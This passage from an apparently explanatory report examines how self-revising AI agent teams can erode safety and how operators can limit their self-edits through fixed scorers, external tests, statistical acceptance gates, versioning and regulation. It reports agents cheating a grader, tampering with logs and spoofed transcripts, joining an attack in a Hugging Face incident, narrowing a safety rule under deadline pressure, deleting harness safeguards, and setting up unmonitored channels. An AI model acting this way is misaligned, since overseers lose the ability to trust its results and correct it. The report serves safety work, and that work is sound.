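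Reading a team's revisions works best when the harm is visible in a single edit. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe even though each stored lesson was harmless, and retrieving more lessons at a time made the problem worse. AFlow's final arrangement also looked harmless. In both cases, an operator could approve every line and still end up with a less safe system. Private jargon, such as Emergence's agents used, would make the revisions even harder to read.

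Restoring an instruction's original wording may not restore the behaviour either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with a language model whose self-description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. The researcher replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the model build up memories under it, then restored the original description but kept the memories. The model's answers remained more decisive than before and fitted the restored description poorly. A single judge model scored the answers, so the evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that an operator who undoes a rule should also look for notes written while the rule was in force. Chen and colleagues make the general point that one successful path proves an attack, whereas a repair has to reach every place where the influence could become active again.

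Agents may also interfere with the records that people inspect. Greenblatt reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Inspection is most reliable when the agents can't write to those records.

### Agents that object

The second reply is that open channels carry warnings as well as bad ideas. In the DeepMind study, other agents organised against the cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, at least one agent refused to take part, and a passage of the *Brief independent investigation* quoted by a LessWrong commenter shows it recognising another agent's uploads as malicious. If designers cut all contact between agents, an agent that notices misconduct can't warn the others, and people lose messages that would help them work out what happened.

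How much this helps depends on what the objectors do. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident did not join the attack, but that does not mean they reported it. Some may never have read the messages, or may have been busy with their own tasks. A report also has to reach a person or a program outside the team that can stop the run.

A self-revising team could also lose the habit of reporting problems. If an agent stops work to raise an alarm, the team may miss its deadline, which counts as a failure under a score based only on finished tasks. The next review might then lead the team to raise fewer alarms, just as the repair team learned to ask fewer questions about login code.

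## Setting limits on what a team may change about itself

The repair team could narrow its rule about login code because its designers had left the rule in a file that the team could edit. They could have kept the rule out of reach, or made any new wording pass a test before it took effect. A procedure for admitting revisions does both:

1. The designers list what stays fixed: the scorer, the permissions, the safety rules and the logs.
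2. The team proposes changes to anything else.
3. A program outside the team tests each proposal, both on ordinary tasks and on safety.
4. If the proposal passes, the program saves the whole team as a new numbered version.
5. The operator keeps whatever it takes to return to an earlier version.

Chen and colleagues likewise separate proposing a change from selecting and committing it. They also let the last step quarantine a change, so an operator doesn't have to choose between adopting a promising edit at once and discarding it.

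### What the team cannot edit

An agent that edits its own harness (another word for scaffold) may delete its safety restrictions, or find a way to get the test answers without doing the task. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes these two risks and a system that keeps all its safeguards in parts the agent can't modify. One check accepts only edits to the harness, and another scans test runs for signs of cheating. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also protect the test data and the record of how many tests the system has used up. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, adds the choice of test tasks to the list of things to protect, since an agent that picks its own could raise its score by picking easier ones.

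The case for these limits rests more on reasoning than on experiments. If a team can rewrite its scorer, a higher score may reflect only the rewriting. But a fixed scorer can be wrong, and the team then can't correct it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that may edit its local scorer only when that scorer disagrees with real-world results. Under this rule, a repair team could add a missing test after a repair passed every existing test but broke the live product. The system also has a list of parts it may edit. According to the paper, its limits can reject useful but more invasive changes.

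### Testing a proposal

*SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes one component at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so a difference in results points to that component. This rules out some useful changes, such as a new format for the locator's reports, which would fail unless the editor changed too. An operator could admit both edits together but should still record them separately. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) warns that treating an update as a single unit hides which of its lasting changes matter for safety.

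A new version can also score higher by luck. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared a rule that accepts any version that scores higher with several stricter rules. The stricter rules included their own, TRUST, and two versions of SGM, Wu and colleagues' method. Agents revised themselves for 30 rounds on reading questions or programming problems. The table averages the results over three benchmarks and two models.

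| Rule | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful proposals accepted | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE, which tests each round separately | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| SGM, better of two versions | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

Nearly half the changes the simple rule accepted were not improvements. TRUST rejected about six in seven helpful proposals but still finished slightly ahead on average, because it rarely lost its earlier gains. The simple rule finished ahead in two of the six combinations. These results concern task scores, not safety, but they show that a strict gate can still allow progress and that a gate can be too strict.

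SGM is strict because it limits the chance that a system will ever accept a change that doesn't help, however many it tries. One way to do this is to divide a total error allowance $\delta$ among the attempts, so that attempt $k$ gets

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With an allowance of 5%, the first attempt may go wrong 2.5% of the time, but the tenth only 0.045% of the time. Wu and colleagues calculated that one of their tests would recognise a real improvement of a certain size 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth attempt. The more changes a team has tried, the harder it becomes to get a good one accepted without running more tests. TRUST instead limits the share of accepted changes that do serious harm, so it can relax its tests as accepted changes accumulate.

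Careful testing also requires more evaluations. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a quick check on eight tasks let at least one useless or harmful change through in 76.5% of runs. SGM let none through in 2,000 runs and raised the final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. When they tightened each task's accuracy requirement, the quick check made no mistakes either, and the extra testing brought no benefit. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far a system can reliably improve itself.

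### Small losses and rare failures

A score for fixed bugs doesn't reflect whether the team asks about login code, so safety needs tests of its own. Suppose the operator lets each revision lower a safety score by up to half a point compared with the version before it. After 20 revisions, the total loss can reach

$$20 \times 0.5 = 10 \text{ points},$$

even though every revision passed. If the operator instead rejects any version that scores more than one point below the original, the total loss can't exceed one point, apart from errors in measurement.

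The comparison with the original also takes fewer tests. If the team behaves safely in 95% of test cases, the operator needs about 16,000 cases per version before a drop of half a percentage point equals two standard errors. For a 10-point drop, the operator needs only about 70 cases per version.

Statisticians who study medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control the error rate. TRUST controls errors, but it compares each version with the previous one, and in the main experiments it tolerated a loss of up to 10 points from each change. The actual losses were tiny, but the guarantee would allow larger ones to add up, so an operator would still need to compare new versions with the original.

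That comparison can become outdated. A repair team that has moved to new programming languages may get requests that its first version never handled. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the statistical guarantees of earlier methods also depend on the data staying the same throughout. The operator therefore has to add new safety tests as the work changes, and run the original version on them too if it can do the task.

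Rare failures are a separate problem. Suppose a version passes 300 independent safety tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

So the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a rate just under that would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 tasks. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. The tests also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one request are closer to a single test.

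Repeated proposals weaken the result further. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the team submits 20 such versions, each with a fresh set of tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The log must therefore include rejected proposals as well as accepted ones.

### Saving versions and undoing them

*SafeEvolve* stores each accepted edit as a version, with the evidence for it and the information needed to reverse it. These records take little storage, but reverting to an earlier version can erase what the team has learned since. Suppose version 12 narrowed the login rule and the operator notices at version 18. Restoring version 11 in full discards the lessons from versions 13 to 18, most of them probably harmless. Restoring only the old rule keeps those lessons, including any that reflect the narrower rule. If each lesson is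 labeled with the version that produced it, the operator knows which ones to check.

Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair whatever later develops from a bad change, or on what happens once a repaired system starts adapting again. The repair team could easily narrow the rule a second time, since late repairs would still count as failures. After undoing a change, the operator should let the team revise itself for a while and then repeat the safety tests. If the team has narrowed the rule again, the rule belongs on the list of things the team may not change.

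### Why practical systems do not wait for proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter standard for self-revision. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its goal. If $U$ is the expected future score, the program has to prove that

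$$U(\text{rewrite now}) > U(\text{keep searching}).$$

The program must therefore show both that the new code is better than the old and that it would gain nothing by waiting for a better rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

For a repair team, someone would have to write axioms that predict how a language model responds to a changed instruction and which bugs people will report next month. Wu and colleagues note that a proof can handle uncertainty by using probabilities. The difficulty is getting an accurate model of a complex learning system and then proving something about it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which describes the predecessor of the hyperagents, calls requiring a proof impractical and uses experiments instead. Later systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) do the same. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides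 its search by a measure based on all of a version's descendants.

Requiring a proof wouldn't necessarily have preserved the login rule either. If the goal in the axioms counted only bugs fixed within an hour, the program might well prove that dropping the question was useful. A proof requirement keeps lucky test results from justifying a change, but it can't add a restriction that the designers left out of the goal.

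### Who approves a change

A person who approves every change may catch an edit like the narrowed login rule. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* recommends reviewing evolved code before use. But suppose a team does 20 tasks a day and makes five edits after each. At three minutes per edit, the reviewer spends five hours a day reading, and will probably start approving edits unread. Even a careful reviewer can miss harm caused by a combination of notes that each look harmless.

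The alternative is to ask a person only about some kinds of change. Chen and colleagues' description of how information gains authority offers a useful way to choose which kinds. An observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then a policy for the workflow, and finally permission to use a tool. A repair team could save the observation that login tests are slow without asking anyone, but a rule telling agents to skip those tests would go to a person. The program that admits changes should sort them, because a team that sorted its own edits could label a rule as an observation. For a team that revises itself daily, this seems a better use of a reviewer's time than reading every change, as long as the safety tests still cover the changes that nobody reads.

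Agents could also police one another. In the DeepMind study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and were told not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the grader, the trick spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. About a quarter of the agents audited proofs, boycotted the work or filed complaints.

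The Indian Express reports that the researchers recommend "graduated sanctioning and collective-choice rules" for such swarms. With graduated sanctions, an agent might get a warning for its first false proof and lose the right to post in the library for its second. Under collective-choice rules, agents help set the rules they must follow. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified both in communities that had managed shared pastures and irrigation systems for generations.

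Agents are well placed to notice each other's misconduct because they see the work long before a person does. In the study, though, the objectors outnumbered the cheaters and couldn't save the problem set. They were improvising, so the study doesn't show how well formal sanctions would work. Voting is also less reliable if all the agents run on the same model, since they may all overlook the same fault.

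A designer could let any agent halt a revision and send it for review, but allow only the program outside the team to approve revisions. The agents could then flag problems they notice without a majority of them being able to vote away a safety rule. An agent that objected to every revision could delay useful changes, though, and penalizing false alarms might discourage agents from raising real ones.

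The DeepMind researchers also argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, so designers should provide auditable channels that agents will want to use. Readable text is easier to audit than vectors but slower. If the score rewards speed, a slow official channel gives agents a reason to look for another. One compromise is to require text for anything that can outlast the task, such as proposed rules and the arguments for and against them, and to allow vectors for the rest.

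### Stepping in during a task

A person may also need to correct a team before it has finished. Zhang discusses mid-trace steerability, an idea from the AI company Anthropic, which means that a supervisor can inspect a half-finished run, intervene at a particular point and have the rest of the run adjust sensibly. Zhang found no paper in the survey that makes this a goal of reinforcement learning, though the survey covers only a selection of papers.

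Suppose a supervisor sees the editor changing login code and tells it to stop. If the orchestrator isn't told, it may give the same job to another agent, and the intervention achieves nothing. If the validator treats the change as complete, it may approve a half-edited file, which is worse than not intervening. To intervene well, the supervisor has to know which earlier decision led to the change and which later work depends on it. Zhang compares this to credit assignment and suggests that C3's method of comparing alternative messages could in principle estimate the effects of a human edit.

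A developer could try to train a team to accept corrections by inserting them at random points in practice runs and rewarding the team for completing the corrected job. The developer would also have to count stopping on request as a success. Otherwise the team might learn to rush through the steps where people tend to intervene.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators of medical software have already had to decide how much a product may change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a predetermined change control plan for a device that uses AI. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists its three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and issued its latest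 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Recital 128, which DATUREX reproduces, a system normally counts as new and needs a new assessment if a change may affect its compliance. Changes in a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them as part of the original approval.

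The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The law sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules, which the National Law Review gives as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which modifications count as substantial.

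A team that repairs ordinary software would probably fall outside both sets of rules, but one that screens job applicants or reads medical scans might not. For such a team, it is hard to say what counts as determining a change in advance. A provider can state that the team may add notes about a hospital's file formats and describe how it will test them, but it can't give the wording of a rule that the team will write next year after a mistake nobody has made yet. If regulators accept a description of the range of permitted changes and the tests, an admission procedure could form the core of the plan, but if they want each change spelled out, the provider would have to freeze most of the team. Hyperagents would be hardest to fit into either scheme because they can also rewrite their method for proposing changes.
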